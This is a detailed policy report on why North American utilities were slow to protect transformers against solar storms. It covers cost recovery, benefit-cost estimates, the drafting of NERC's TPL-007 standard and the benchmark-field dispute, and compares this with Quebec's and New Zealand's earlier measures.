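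Outages also spread from one utility to another. The blackout of August 2003 began in Ohio, spread to New York and Ontario, and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. A utility that protects its own transformers can still lose power when a neighbour's grid collapses, so it gets less for its money. Its neighbours also benefit from its spending without contributing. If every utility reasons this way, each may wait for the others to pay for protection.

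Managers may also expect someone else to pay for the recovery. After hurricanes, regulators often let utilities charge customers for repairs, and a blackout across half the country would almost certainly bring federal aid. It is hard to know how much this expectation affects decisions about solar storms, since no company has a reason to admit it.

Given these limits, a share of a few per cent is a reasonable guess for a large blackout. The share probably falls as the disaster grows, as Wiener's point about bankruptcy implies.

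### How cost recovery works

Cost recovery lowers the utility's cost of protection rather than raising its share of the losses from a storm. If customers pay for a blocking device, it costs the utility almost nothing, so bearing even a small share of the losses should be enough to justify installing it.

An investor-owned utility normally buys protective equipment first, then asks its regulator to add it to the utility's rate base, the value of the assets on which it may earn a return. Suppose a utility buys $3 million of blocking devices that will last 30 years, and the regulator allows a return of 8%. In the first year, customers pay $100,000 for depreciation and $240,000 for the return, plus any running costs. The return shrinks each year as the devices depreciate.

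The regulator can refuse a cost it considers imprudent, meaning one that a reasonable manager would not have incurred given what was known at the time. FERC applies this test to interstate transmission rates, which many companies update every year by a formula. State commissions usually examine spending in a months-long rate case, where a blocking device competes for money with new poles and tree-cutting while customers complain about their bills. Generating companies that sell at market prices have no regulated rate, so they recover the cost only if the market price covers it. This matters because many large transformers, including the one that failed at Salem, are at power stations. PolicyRisk's *Solar‑Storm Preparedness Rule Extended* counts 1,354 generator operators among the 2,055 companies and agencies that NERC's solar storm standard covers.

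Utilities could already recover much of this spending before the 2026 complaint. In its 2016 order, FERC found that recovery "will be available" for prudent costs of complying with TPL-007 and its later versions, including monitoring devices. ITC, a transmission company, had argued that requiring companies to install monitors would be neither prudent nor cost-effective, and the Canadian Electricity Association called it too costly. The Foundation for Resilient Societies replied that a monitor for induced current cost only $10,000 to $15,000. FERC required companies to collect the data but did not require them to install monitors.

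For another 2018 report, GAO interviewed state regulators and 13 American and Canadian electricity suppliers. According to Energy Policy Update (2018), some suppliers said that protection against solar storms and nuclear pulses had cost them relatively little so far, and that they expected to recover the money through rates. Recovering the cost of protection against nuclear pulses was less certain, because less is known about them. One supplier with 4.5 million customers expected to spend at least $10 million hardening a planned control centre against a pulse. GAO calculated that this would add $2 to the average customer's bill if the company charged it all in one year.

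The Center for Security Policy and Secure the Grid Coalition wanted utilities to be able to recover the cost of protection beyond the standard. FERC's 2016 promise covers the cost of compliance, but under the early tests in Maine and PJM's territory, the standard would have required further study of only three transformers out of more than 570. A utility that wanted to protect the others, or to prepare for a geoelectric field of 85 V/km, would have to persuade its regulator that the extra spending was prudent. In their complaint, the two groups asked FERC to settle this in advance.

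This gap was real, but it probably explains only part of the delay. Regulators approve plenty of spending that no standard requires, and the complaint gives no example of a regulator rejecting spending on a blocking device. Investor-owned utilities also earn a return on equipment, so if they were sure of recovering the cost, they would have a reason to buy too many devices. They bought hardly any, which suggests that they doubted the benefits, feared that regulators would refuse, or had better uses for the rate increases regulators would tolerate. Commissioner Rosner did not discuss cost recovery in the statement he attached to FERC's denial, *Docket No. EL26-49-000* (2026).

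### Shared spares and insurance

Utilities can reduce the cost of spare transformers by sharing them. Suppose 20 utilities each have a 5% chance of losing a large transformer in a given year. If each keeps its own spare, they need 20. If the failures are independent, three shared spares are enough in 98% of years. At Popik's price of $5 million to $10 million per transformer, sharing saves the group $85 million to $170 million.

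American utilities already pool spare equipment. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which dates from 2006, must sell spares to a fellow member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack, but not to one that loses them in a solar storm. Grid Assurance, a company that several large utilities founded about a decade later, stores equipment for its subscribers and covers solar storms.

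Sharing spares works much less well against a solar storm than against ordinary breakdowns, because a storm can damage many transformers at once. If all 20 utilities lost one on the same night, 17 would have to wait for a factory to build a replacement. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and other countries hit by the storm would be ordering replacements too. At Popik's prices, a spare also costs 14 to 29 times as much as a blocking device, although it is useful after a fire, an attack or an ordinary fault too.

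Insurers face a similar difficulty with extreme storms. They can pay for one burnt warehouse out of the premiums of thousands of customers, but one storm might bring claims from half a continent. They would need very large reserves or have to limit what they pay. They would also have to set a price without knowing how likely such a storm is. Ignoring overheads, $100 million of cover should cost $1 million a year if the storm comes once a century and $100,000 if it comes once in 1,000 years.

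Insurance could still encourage protection if insurers charged less to utilities that had installed it. But a policy on a utility's own equipment and income doesn't cover its customers' losses, so the discount wouldn't reflect them. To change that, lawmakers would have to make utilities liable for those losses and require them to insure against the claims. Customers would then pay for the insurance through their bills.

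### What protection would cost

The lowest estimate comes from the 2010 Oak Ridge study. FERC's executive summary of it puts the cost of protective equipment at less than 20 cents a year for the average residential customer, against damage of $1 trillion to $2 trillion from the most extreme solar storm. Popik's 58 cents is easier to check:

- 2,500 sites × $350,000 per device = $875 million
- $875 million ÷ 150 million ratepayers = $5.83 each
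- $5.83 ÷ 10 years = 58 cents a year

The calculation leaves out interest, which at 5% would raise the figure to 76 cents. It also leaves out maintenance.

Campaigners' estimates have since risen. The Foundation for Resilient Societies' *Think Tank Estimates Five Dollars per American for Nuclear Deterrent* (2017) put the price of blocking devices for critical transformers at about $5 per American, or some $1.6 billion. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2025) put the one-time cost of fitting a commercial device called SolidGround to roughly 6,000 transformers of "high risk design" at about $4 billion, which works out at $667,000 each. Most of the increase since 2016 comes from counting more transformers, but the price per device has also nearly doubled.

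Industry's own figures are harder to find. The Secure the Grid Coalition (2016) reported that utilities put the cost of protecting Maine's grid at $43 million and "independent experts" put it at $12 million. One of those experts was a vendor willing to do the work, so the lower price is credible as an offer but hardly independent. If the national estimate of $4 billion were too low by the same proportion, the true cost would be about $14 billion. Planners at New Zealand's grid operator allow NZ$2 million per blocking device, and at that price 6,000 devices would cost roughly US$7 billion.

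Even $14 billion, spread over 30 years at 5% interest, comes to about $6 per ratepayer a year, which the country could clearly afford. That does not show that the devices are worth buying, because the expected loss per ratepayer is also small on some estimates.

### Two answers to the same question

At the campaigners' price of $4 billion, spread over 30 years at 5%, the yearly cost is:

$4 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05^(−30)) = $0.26 billion

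The expected loss can be calculated from either end of the damage estimates. The national model's 250-year storm costs $1.81 billion a day, and the calculation below assumes a 14-day outage. Lloyd's total already accounts for the length of the outage, and its Carrington-size storm occurs roughly once every 150 years, using a fairly high estimate of the frequency.

- National model: $1.81 billion × 14 ÷ 250 = $0.10 billion a year
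- Lloyd's: $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion ÷ 150 = $4 billion to $17 billion a year

The programme costs about two and a half times as much as it could save according to the national model's figures, but saves 15 to 67 times its cost according to Lloyd's. The two storms differ in frequency by a factor of less than two and in damage by a factor of 24 to 103, so whether the programme is worth its cost depends mainly on how much damage a storm is assumed to do.

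Both results are rough because each counts a storm of only one size, whereas a full calculation would add up the expected losses from storms of every size. In the national model, a 100-year storm costs $1.22 billion a day, or about $17 billion over 14 days. Each year there is a 0.6% chance of a storm between the 100-year and 250-year levels and a 0.4% chance of a larger one. Together these give an expected loss of at least $0.20 billion a year, which is twice the single-storm figure and not far below the cost of the programme. However, both calculations assume that blocking devices would prevent the entire loss, which makes the devices look more worthwhile, and neither includes deaths.

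The programme breaks even when the damage it prevents in one storm, multiplied by the yearly probability of that storm, equals $0.26 billion. If the chance of a Carrington-size storm is 10% per decade, the devices need to prevent about $25 billion of damage. That figure rises to $86 billion at 3% per decade and about $260 billion at 1%. A three-day blackout, the best-supported outcome of an extreme storm, would cost roughly $19 billion to $125 billion depending on its extent. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the programme even if they agreed that few transformers would burn out.

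Oughton and colleagues doubt that Lloyd's scenario is realistic, because operators or protective relays would disconnect transformers before the current destroyed them. A 2016 study by the consultancy PwC, which they find more plausible, put the cost of a three-day blackout in major European cities at €5.7 billion. But a planner who thinks Lloyd's is probably wrong may still want the protection. If the planner gives Lloyd's lower total a 4% chance of being right and the national model's figure a 96% chance, the expected saving roughly equals the cost. If the programme cost $14 billion, Lloyd's total would need a 21% chance of being right for the protection to break even.

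The share of the loss that utilities bear affects their decision only if the damage is large. If Lloyd's lower estimate of the total loss is right, utilities would benefit from buying the devices only if they bore at least 6.5% of it, and they would probably bear less. Society would then be seriously underinvesting in protection because utilities bear too little of the loss. If the national model's estimate is closer to the truth, the devices are a poor investment, and utilities would have declined them even if they bore the whole loss.

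The campaigners claim that harmonics from ordinary solar activity cost $10 billion a year, even without extreme storms. If they are right, the devices would pay for themselves by preventing just 3% of that loss. The complaint cites Senate testimony, an insurer's report and a 2014 study of insurance claims for industrial electrical equipment. The 2014 study found a statistical link between geomagnetic activity and equipment failures, but this doesn't show how much of the damage a blocking device would prevent. A utility could find out by fitting devices in one part of its network and comparing later insurance claims there with those elsewhere. It has little reason to do so, because its customers and their insurers pay for most of this damage.

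### New Zealand's benefit-cost ratios

The most detailed study of whether particular measures are worth their cost looks at New Zealand's grid. Oughton and colleagues worked with Transpower, the national grid operator, which supplied network data and staff time and helped define the scenarios.

The researchers assumed that any substation receiving more than 500 A of induced current would go out of service, because its operators or relays would disconnect the transformers before they failed. Affected areas would lose power for three days while the storm passed, and restoration would take up to three more. The North Island would have to cut its demand by 20%, because it would lose its supply from the south. Without protection, New Zealand would lose NZ$0.74 billion to NZ$1.48 billion of output, depending on which of four economic methods the researchers used.

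The cheapest measure was a switching plan, which seven engineers could write in four weeks. In another four weeks they could add an islanding plan, which keeps one large power station connected directly to an aluminium smelter. The researchers also tested blocking devices at 12 and at 34 locations. They divided the loss each measure avoided by its cost. The highest ratios were 330 to 1 for switching with islanding and 34.4 to 1 for blocking devices.

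These ratios assume that the storm occurs. The researchers compared the losses with and without protection during the storm, did not multiply by its probability, and left a probability-weighted analysis to future work. They did not give the storm a return period either. If the measures last 30 years and future savings are discounted at 5% a year, the weighted ratio is:

published ratio × p × (1 − 1.05^(−30)) ÷ 0.05

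For a 150-year storm this means multiplying by about 0.10, and for a 250-year storm by 0.06.

| Measure | Cost | Ratio if the storm occurs | Weighted, 150-year storm | Weighted, 250-year storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | NZ$0.25 million | 28–55 | 2.9–5.6 | 1.7–3.4 |
| Switching and islanding | NZ$0.5 million | 181–330 | 19–34 | 11–20 |
| With 12 blocking devices | NZ$24.75 million | 16.5–34.4 | 1.7–3.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
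| With 34 blocking devices | NZ$68.75 million | 7.3–14.6 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.4–0.9 |

Operating plans remain an excellent investment after weighting, but a measure can have a high benefit-cost ratio and still avoid little of the loss. The switching plan on its own avoids only NZ$7 million to NZ$14 million, about 1% of the loss, and its ratio is high because it costs so little. Twelve blocking devices avoid more than half of the loss and roughly pay for themselves even against a 250-year storm.

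The larger set of devices looks worse when judged by what the extra devices add. Going from 12 to 34 costs another NZ$44 million and avoids a further NZ$94 million to NZ$152 million in losses if the storm occurs, or 2.1 to 3.5 times the extra cost. After weighting for the chance of a storm expected once in 150 years, each extra dollar saves only 22 to 36 cents. National programmes in general can have the same problem. The first few devices go to the most exposed sites, so a programme of thousands can look worthwhile on average even if many of its devices are not worth installing.

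Some of the study's choices probably make protection look better than it is. The researchers assumed that a grid with blocking devices would recover in three or four days instead of six, and they left out the cost of maintaining the devices and updating the plans. They also left out damage to factories, which makes protection look less worthwhile. If the smelter lost power for more than about four hours, the aluminium in its pots would solidify, and replacing the equipment would cost around NZ$500 million. Including that would make the islanding plan look even better.

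The weighted ratios also indicate how much of the loss a utility must bear before protection is in its own interest. Against a 150-year storm, a company would pay for switching and islanding if it bore 3% to 5% of the loss, but for the package with 12 blocking devices only if it bore 28% to 59%. Weak incentives could therefore plausibly explain why a utility hasn't installed the hardware, but it has little excuse for lacking an operating plan.

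## How the North American standards were written

FERC approved the current solar storm standard, TPL-007-4, in March 2020, 31 years after the Quebec blackout. NERC spent only about a seventh of those years drafting or revising the standard, though campaigners blame the delay on its industry-run process. That process affected the standard's requirements more than its timing.

### Where the 31 years went

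| Period | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989 – August 2005 | 16 years 5 months | No federal body could impose a reliability standard |
| August 2005 – May 2013 | 7 years 9 months | The law allowed FERC to order a standard, but it did not |
| May 2013 – January 2015 | 1 year 8 months | NERC drafted and balloted the first version |
| January 2015 – September 2016 | 1 year 8 months | FERC reviewed it |
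| September 2016 – January 2018 | 1 year 4 months | NERC wrote the second version |
| January – November 2018 | 10 months | FERC reviewed it |
| November 2018 – February 2020 | 1 year 3 months | NERC wrote the third and fourth versions |
| February – March 2020 | 1 month | FERC approved the fourth version |

The second period is the hardest to excuse. According to NERC's *Petition for Approval of Proposed Reliability Standard TPL-007-4* (2020), FERC certified NERC in July 2006 and from then on could order it to write a standard on solar storms. FERC waited almost seven years to do so, until Order No. 779 of 16 May 2013. FERC said it was acting because a storm could have severe, widespread effects and no standard dealt with one, but both had already been true in 2006. Some of the time went into making the industry's voluntary standards binding. The Oak Ridge study of 2010 and NERC's own report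 of 2012 probably made further delay harder.

Order No. 779 split the work into two stages. For the first, NERC had six months from the order's effective date to write a standard on operating procedures. That standard, EOP-010-1, requires transmission operators to have and use a procedure for solar storms. FERC approved it in June 2014 in Order No. 797. For the second stage, NERC had 18 months to write a standard requiring companies to study their grids and fix the weaknesses they found. FERC said the fixes could not be limited to operating procedures or training unless the studies showed these would be enough.

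NERC met its deadlines, filing the second version about four months early and the fourth nearly five months early (the third only added an option for Canadian companies). If the drafting was slow, FERC's deadlines allowed for that. The voting was quick. For the fourth version, NERC held one 45-day comment period with a first ballot, then a ten-day final ballot in November 2019, in which the text received 78.95% approval.

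FERC's first review was its longest. The commission proposed to approve the standard in May 2015, took comments from 28 parties and held a technical conference in March 2016. A month later NERC reported an error in one of its supporting papers and corrected it in June. FERC approved the standard that September in Order No. 830.

The approved rules had a five-year phase-in, so companies did not have to protect their grids right away. NERC's drafters had first proposed four years, but added a year after many in the industry objected that this was too short. FERC asked whether the phase-in could be shorter, then accepted it. After later revisions, companies had until the start of 2023 to finish their first studies and until the start of 2024 to write any plan for repairs. Those that need new hardware have four more years, so a weakness found in the first round could lawfully remain until January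 2028, almost 39 years after the Quebec blackout. Companies must repeat the studies at least every five years. PJM and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, were studying their systems again in 2026.

### What the standard requires

TPL-007 covers networks with grounded transformers that operate above 200 kV. Planners must simulate a reference storm, the benchmark event, which NERC describes as the worst to expect in a century. They model it at both peak and off-peak demand. The strength of the storm's geoelectric field at its peak is:

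E = 8 × α × β

The 8 is in volts per kilometre. α is the latitude factor, and β adjusts for the ground, with a value of 1 for the resistive rock of Quebec. At a geomagnetic latitude of 50 degrees, close to that of PJM's site in Pennsylvania:

- α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × 50) = 0.314
- E = 8 × 0.314 × 1 = 2.5 V/km

NERC also gives planners a table that rounds this α to 0.3, which makes the field 2.4 V/km. The ground makes a bigger difference. NERC's β values for the benchmark event range from 0.21 to 1.17, so the field at this latitude could be from 0.5 to 2.9 V/km.

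A grid passes the test if its voltage does not collapse, failures do not cascade from one part to another and the network does not break apart uncontrollably. Planners may assume that operators cut off some customers to achieve this. The standard says only that such cuts "should be minimized", and when FERC asked what that meant, NERC answered that planners should not cut more than they need to prevent a collapse. A grid can therefore pass even if many people lose power.

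Planners also calculate the current in each transformer and report it to the owner. If the current reaches 75 A per phase, the owner has 24 months to study whether the transformer would overheat. The 200 km line in the earlier example, with a resistance of 2 ohms, would carry about 84 A per phase in a field of 2.5 V/km, enough to require a study. If β were below about 0.9, the same line would carry less than 75 A per phase and the owner would not have to do the study.

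That makes the quality of the ground data important. NERC used models from the US Geological Survey, each of which assumes that ground conductivity within a region changes only with depth. The Survey itself told FERC that this was a "gross simplification". Planners may use a better local model if they can justify it.

If a grid fails the test, the planner must write a corrective action plan within a year. The company then has two years to carry out measures that need no hardware and four years to install any equipment. The plan can consist of new equipment, different relay settings, operating procedures or arrangements to reduce demand. The standard never requires a blocking device if another measure would fix the problem.

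Since the second version, planners have also had to study a supplemental event, a storm with a stronger field over a smaller area. The scaling works in the same way, with slightly different ground factors:

| | Benchmark event | Supplemental event |
|---|---|---|
| Peak field before scaling | 8 V/km | 12 V/km |
| At latitude 50, Quebec-type rock | 2.5 V/km | 3.8 V/km |
| At latitude 50, lowest ground factor | 0.5 V/km | 0.8 V/km |
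| At latitude 50, highest ground factor | 2.9 V/km | 4.5 V/km |
| Current in the example line, Quebec-type rock | 84 A per phase | 126 A per phase |
| Current that triggers a heating study | 75 A per phase | 85 A per phase |

### The dispute over 8 V/km

NERC's drafting team started from magnetic records that a chain of observatories in northern Europe had made between 1993 and 2013. The team grouped the stations into four squares, each about 500 km wide, and averaged the electric field across each square. It then extrapolated to the strongest average field expected in such a square once in a century. The estimate was between 3 and 8 V/km, and NERC chose 8 V/km for the standard. The top of the 95% confidence range was 5.77 V/km, as FERC pointed out in January 2017 when it refused to reconsider its approval of the standard.

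Drafters who wanted the mildest storm they could defend would probably not have chosen a value about 40% above the top of that range. The data are a weaker point, because twenty years is a short record for estimating a 100-year storm, and the record began four years after the 1989 storm that blacked out Quebec. NERC did use the 1989 storm to set how the benchmark's field rises and falls over time, but not how strong its peak should be.

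Most of the argument was about averaging the electric field over an area. Suppose the field at four stations in one square is 20, 6, 4 and 2 V/km, for an average of 8. NERC argued that the average is the right figure for predicting voltage collapse, which depends on conditions across a whole region. Applying 20 V/km everywhere would greatly exaggerate the risk of collapse. The utility trade associations agreed, and warned that customers would pay for protection that did little for reliability. But a transformer near the first station would face two and a half times the average field, and its owner needs to know whether it would burn out.

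Critics wanted NERC to use 20 V/km, or a field that matched the storms of 1859 or 1921. The 20 V/km figure came from NERC's own 2012 report, which took it from a paper that extended a graph of past readings by eye. Later writers misreported the Swedish figure for 1921 as 20 V/km too, but the paper's estimate does not make that figure correct. The critics also disagreed with each other. One commenter wanted a storm the size of the 1859 Carrington event, while the engineer C. T. Gaunt, who also thought NERC's benchmark might be too low, said that event was probably rarer than once a century.

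The Foundation for Resilient Societies argued that NERC should have used readings from the United States and Canada, and that these would probably have shown the benchmark to be far too low. FERC replied that this was speculation, which was true, but the Foundation could offer little evidence while utilities did not release most of their readings of induced current. John Kappenman compared NERC's model with some past readings and said it predicted less current than storms had produced.

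The most useful evidence came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In September 2015 its researchers analysed the same European data, but treated eight stations separately instead of averaging them. Their estimates of the once-a-century peak ranged from 8.4 to 16.6 V/km, with a mean of 13.2. All eight estimates were above NERC's figure of 8 V/km and below the critics' figure of 20. FERC concluded that 20 might be too high.

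FERC also pointed to a 2015 paper that NERC had cited. Some members of the drafting team had helped write the paper, which defended the averaging method but called the choice of 500 km "subjective" and described the work as only a beginning. FERC therefore approved the 8 V/km benchmark but told NERC to stop relying on averaged data alone.

FERC had suggested a second test at 20 V/km. The trade associations opposed it but proposed that, if FERC insisted, planners could move a "local hot spot" around the map and see how it affected the grid. The supplemental event follows that idea. Its peak of 12 V/km covers an area about 100 km from north to south and longer from east to west, and the surge lasts two to five minutes. Planners can apply the stronger field to their whole area, or to part of it and the benchmark field to the rest.

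The supplemental event is an improvement, but it may still be too weak for the most exposed places. With the highest ground factor and no reduction for latitude, it gives about 14 V/km. The national model by Oughton and colleagues later put the peak at the worst American site at about 25 V/km in a 100-year storm. Such a peak would affect too few transformers to threaten the whole grid, so any shortfall matters more for owners of individual transformers than for the risk of a continental blackout.

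### Which objections changed the text

Resilient Societies and others had complained that the first version did too little about local peaks and did not require utilities to collect data on induced current. FERC had raised both points in its May 2015 proposal, along with the lack of deadlines for repairs. NERC addressed all three in the second version. It's hard to know how much the outside critics contributed, because FERC had independent reasons for each change.

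The second version still had a large gap. Planners had to study the supplemental event, but if they found that it would cause a cascading failure, they only had to evaluate possible actions. They did not have to take any. NERC defended this on several grounds:

- There were few observations of local peaks, and software for modelling them was new.
- Cautious planners would apply 12 V/km everywhere, so the supplemental event would in practice replace the benchmark.
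- Repairs for the benchmark event, together with the operating procedures under EOP-010-1, would already give a good deal of protection.

The trade associations added that the cost might exceed the benefit, because a local peak was unlikely to affect a wide area. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which owns dams and power plants, opposed them, saying that looking for weaknesses was a poor use of money if nobody then had to fix them. Resilient Societies agreed with the Bureau.

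FERC sided with the Bureau. In Order No. 851, *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), it approved the second version but ordered NERC to require corrective action plans for the supplemental event too. It pointed out that NERC was willing to require repairs based on its 500 km squares, which were no less uncertain than the size of a local peak. It also noted that planners could apply the stronger field to only part of their territory. The fourth version includes this requirement.

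Order No. 851 also required companies to get approval before extending their repair deadlines. The second version had let a company extend its own deadline when something outside its control, such as a permit or a late delivery, caused a delay. NERC said it would check afterwards whether the excuse was reasonable, but FERC answered that by then the repair would already be late. The trade associations had supported case-by-case extensions during the first review but now called them a burden.

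Industry also won the longer phase-in and persuaded FERC to drop its plan for compulsory monitors of induced current. Under the fourth version, a planner needs readings from only one monitor, either in its area or elsewhere in the system it models. One monitor is very little for a territory the size of PJM's, given how much readings from neighbouring monitors differed in May 2024.

The objections that failed were mostly about numbers. NERC had derived its latitude factor from 12 storms. The Los Alamos researchers used 122 and found that, for the nine most severe, the factor should have been up to two or three times higher at some latitudes. They suggested doubling it as a precaution, which would raise the benchmark field at latitude 50 from 2.5 to 5 V/km. FERC approved NERC's factor and ordered more research. That decision was reasonable in 2016, since one of the Los Alamos researchers, Scott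 Backhaus, had advised FERC to adopt NERC's analysis for the time being and refine it later. But the fourth version of the standard still uses the same formula, and this seems to be the strongest objection that NERC has not answered in the text.

Gaunt wanted owners to study any transformer that would carry 15 A per phase, because he believed the South African transformers had started to deteriorate at currents far below 75 A. FERC found his evidence inconclusive. Meanwhile, NERC's case for 75 A had become weaker, because in 2016 it corrected its figure for how hot a transformer would get at that current from 150°C to 172°C. FERC accepted 75 A anyway because an engineering standard sets the limit at 200°C. Rivers and colleagues use stricter limits for ageing insulation, and by those limits 172°C is too hot for any transformer more than 25 years old.

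The threshold and the benchmark together determine how many transformers are examined. The early tests had identified only three across Maine and PJM's territory, and Resilient Societies calculated that no transformer in the Wisconsin network of ATC, a transmission company, would need a study. A benchmark of 20 V/km would have raised the number in Maine from one to eight.

After Order No. 830, Resilient Societies asked FERC to multiply the expected field by a safety factor of two to four. FERC refused, saying that NERC had given an adequate technical basis for its benchmark and that such a factor would be arbitrary. The group had also appealed within NERC, but a panel rejected the appeal because NERC's rules allow appeals only about procedure, not a standard's technical content. Critics who think NERC has chosen the wrong number would therefore have to outvote the industry, which is unrealistic,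 or persuade FERC, which by law must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

The campaigners are right that the industry's control weakened the duties the standard imposes. NERC's drafts left out repair deadlines, then any duty to fix vulnerabilities to local peaks, and let companies grant themselves extensions. FERC had to order NERC to correct each of these flaws, sometimes twice. The evidence that NERC distorted the science is much weaker. Its benchmark was higher than its own statistics required, and independent researchers' estimates differed from it by a factor of about two, which is within the range of honest disagreement about a 100-year storm.

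### What have utilities installed?

Outsiders can't tell how much equipment TPL-007 has led utilities to install. A planner must send its assessment and any corrective action plan to neighbouring planners and to the coordinator that oversees reliability in its region. Other companies with a role in running the grid can request copies only if they have a "reliability-related need". The standard gives researchers, journalists and customers no right to see either document.

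Resilient Societies asked FERC to make utilities disclose each year what they had done to protect their transformers. FERC saw no need, because its own staff, NERC and NERC's regional bodies could inspect the utilities' plans. Regulators can therefore check compliance, but outsiders can't tell whether the standard is achieving much. FERC also declined to make utilities report the damage or disruption that storms had caused, though it said it might ask for this later.

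FERC was much more willing to make measurements public. The trade associations argued that an attacker could combine readings of induced current with other information to work out how the grid was configured. FERC found this vague and said that such readings should not normally be confidential. It told NERC to collect them from May 2013 onwards and make them available. As a result, researchers can study the currents that reach the grid but not what utilities have done about them.

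Some of this is worth keeping secret, because a list of the transformers whose loss would black out a city would help a saboteur. But NERC could leave out site names and publish totals, such as the number of transformers that reached 75 A, the number of corrective action plans, and how many of those plans included blocking devices. FERC did order a report on how often companies miss their repair deadlines and why, but such a report doesn't show how many companies found nothing to repair.

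Without those totals, a low number of blocking devices could mean that most grids passed, that cheaper measures were enough, or that the test was too easy. The early studies identified few transformers, and plans can rely on operating procedures, so the standard has probably led to far more modelling than new hardware.

### A slower case and a faster one

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 14 years and three months, from February 2011 to May 2025, to refuse Resilient Societies' petition on backup power for spent fuel pools. That is more than twice as long as FERC and NERC needed to get from Order No. 779 to the fourth version of TPL-007. The commission writes its own rules without an industry vote, so balloting cannot explain the delay. The petition came from a small non-profit and concerned a disaster that had not happened, so the commission had little reason to hurry.

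NERC moved much faster on the danger from data centres that suddenly switch to backup power. It published a review of one such incident in January 2025. In October 2025 the US energy secretary told FERC to consider new rules for connecting very large customers, and in March 2026 NERC promised to file its first standards by the end of the year. On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to write rules by 31 December for "computational loads", which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines. FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could offer.

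Six days later, data centres in northern Virginia that had been drawing 3.8 gigawatts dropped off PJM's grid, in what PJM called the largest event of its kind in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). The new standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would cover sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about eight months after formal drafting began in March and less than two years after the first incident review.

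Part of the contrast with solar storms comes from comparing different kinds of rule. The first data centre standards cover only what NERC calls "essential actions", with more to follow in 2027. Their closest solar storm equivalent is EOP-010-1, the standard on operating procedures, for which FERC set a six-month deadline. NERC can evidently write a simple standard in less than a year when it has to. The bigger difference is in how long it took for anyone to tell NERC to start. This took under two years for data centres and 24 years for solar storms, or almost seven counting from when FERC certified NERC.

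The frequency of incidents probably explains much of that. Data centres had already disturbed the grid several times, and each incident gave engineers new measurements and regulators another reason to act. The Quebec blackout was a single event in another country, and nothing as bad followed. Money and politics also contributed. Electricity demand was growing faster than it had in two decades, largely because of data centres, and a cabinet member wanted them connected quickly.

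The industry also had different interests in the two cases. When utilities vote on solar storm rules, they decide how much work to give themselves. The data centre standards protect utilities from equipment they don't control, and put new duties on so many other companies that NERC has to change its registration rules to include them. This difference probably affected how willingly utilities voted, but the data centre threat was also more urgent, and nobody has separated the two effects.

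The computational-load standards still need FERC's approval, and companies will then need time to comply. With solar storms, complying took longer than drafting the standard. FERC approved the first version of TPL-007 in 2016, and planners had until 2023 to finish their first studies.

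## Grid operators and governments that acted sooner

By the start of 2023, when North American planners finished their first studies under TPL-007, Quebec had been protecting its grid for more than thirty years and New Zealand for about twenty. Both began before any mandatory standard existed. Comparing them with places that waited is one way to test whether industry resistance, reasonable doubt or weak incentives caused the delay.

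### Quebec after the blackout

Hydro-Québec began with the cheapest repair, resetting the protective relays that had tripped too early. It did this within months of the 1989 blackout, according to Electricity Forum's *Grid is smarter*, a repost of a CBC report. During a storm alert, it now prevents the compensators' relays from tripping, so they only sound an alarm.

The utility also changed how it runs the grid during a storm. Béland and Small describe instruments at eight substations that measure the voltage 60 times a second. Saturated transformers distort the voltage wave, so its positive and negative peaks differ in height. If the difference exceeds 2.2%, or a severe storm is under way, operators lower the power limit on major lines by 10%, bring as many lines as possible into service and suspend tests.

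The expensive part of Hydro-Québec's upgrades was a set of series capacitors, which it finished installing in 1996. Electricity Forum says the upgrades cost $1.2 billion, a figure it attributes to NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. Resetting relays costs little, so nearly all of that probably went on the capacitors. But Hydro-Québec had planned them before the blackout, mostly to keep its very long lines stable. When it reviewed the plan afterwards, it concluded that they would also help by blocking induced current. The $1.2 billion is therefore weak evidence of how much the blackout made Quebec spend, and the contrast between Quebec and utilities that escaped damage in 1989 is weaker than it first appears.

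It is also unclear who paid. Roodman says the Canadian government did, but Hydro-Québec belongs to the province and normally pays for its grid through customers' bills.

Hydro-Québec's *Demande d’accès à l’information DAI-2026-0421* (2026), a reply to a public records request, reports that no solar storm has caused an outage on the utility's transmission network since 2000. That period includes the storms of October 2003 and May 2024, but neither was as strong as the one in March 1989. Space Weather Archive's *The Great Québec Blackout* (2021) reports that Emanuel Bernabeu, an engineer at PJM, believes Quebec would keep its power if the 1989 storm struck again. This is plausible, because Hydro-Québec has fixed the fault that brought the grid down. Béland and Small went further, writing that the network could cope with "any realistic geomagnetic storm", though no storm has yet tested that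 claim.

The blackout changed practice in the United States too. By November 2000 the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, whose members include utilities in New York, New England and eastern Canada, had written procedures for solar storms. Members were to suspend maintenance, return idle lines to service and keep critical lines below 90% of their security limits. FERC did not approve a mandatory equivalent until more than 13 years later. Some of the most exposed American utilities had an operating plan long before regulators required one, which partly answers the charge that the industry neglected even cheap measures.

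### New Zealand's switching plan

Until 2001, New Zealand's engineers thought solar storms posed little risk to their grid. Their lines were short by North American standards, and the country lies at a middle latitude. Many transformers also had resistors between the neutral point and the ground to keep out stray current from the direct-current link between the two main islands. On 6 November 2001, a transformer in Dunedin failed and voltage equipment in Christchurch tripped at the same moment. Staff took 15 to 20 minutes to suspect a solar storm, and confirmed it by searching the internet for a warning.

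Transpower, the state-owned company that owns and runs New Zealand's national grid, subscribed to American solar storm warnings and wrote a plan for disconnecting vulnerable equipment. Operators followed the plan in November 2003 and saw induced currents fall at once, though Béland and Small cautioned that nobody had yet analysed whether the plan caused the drop.

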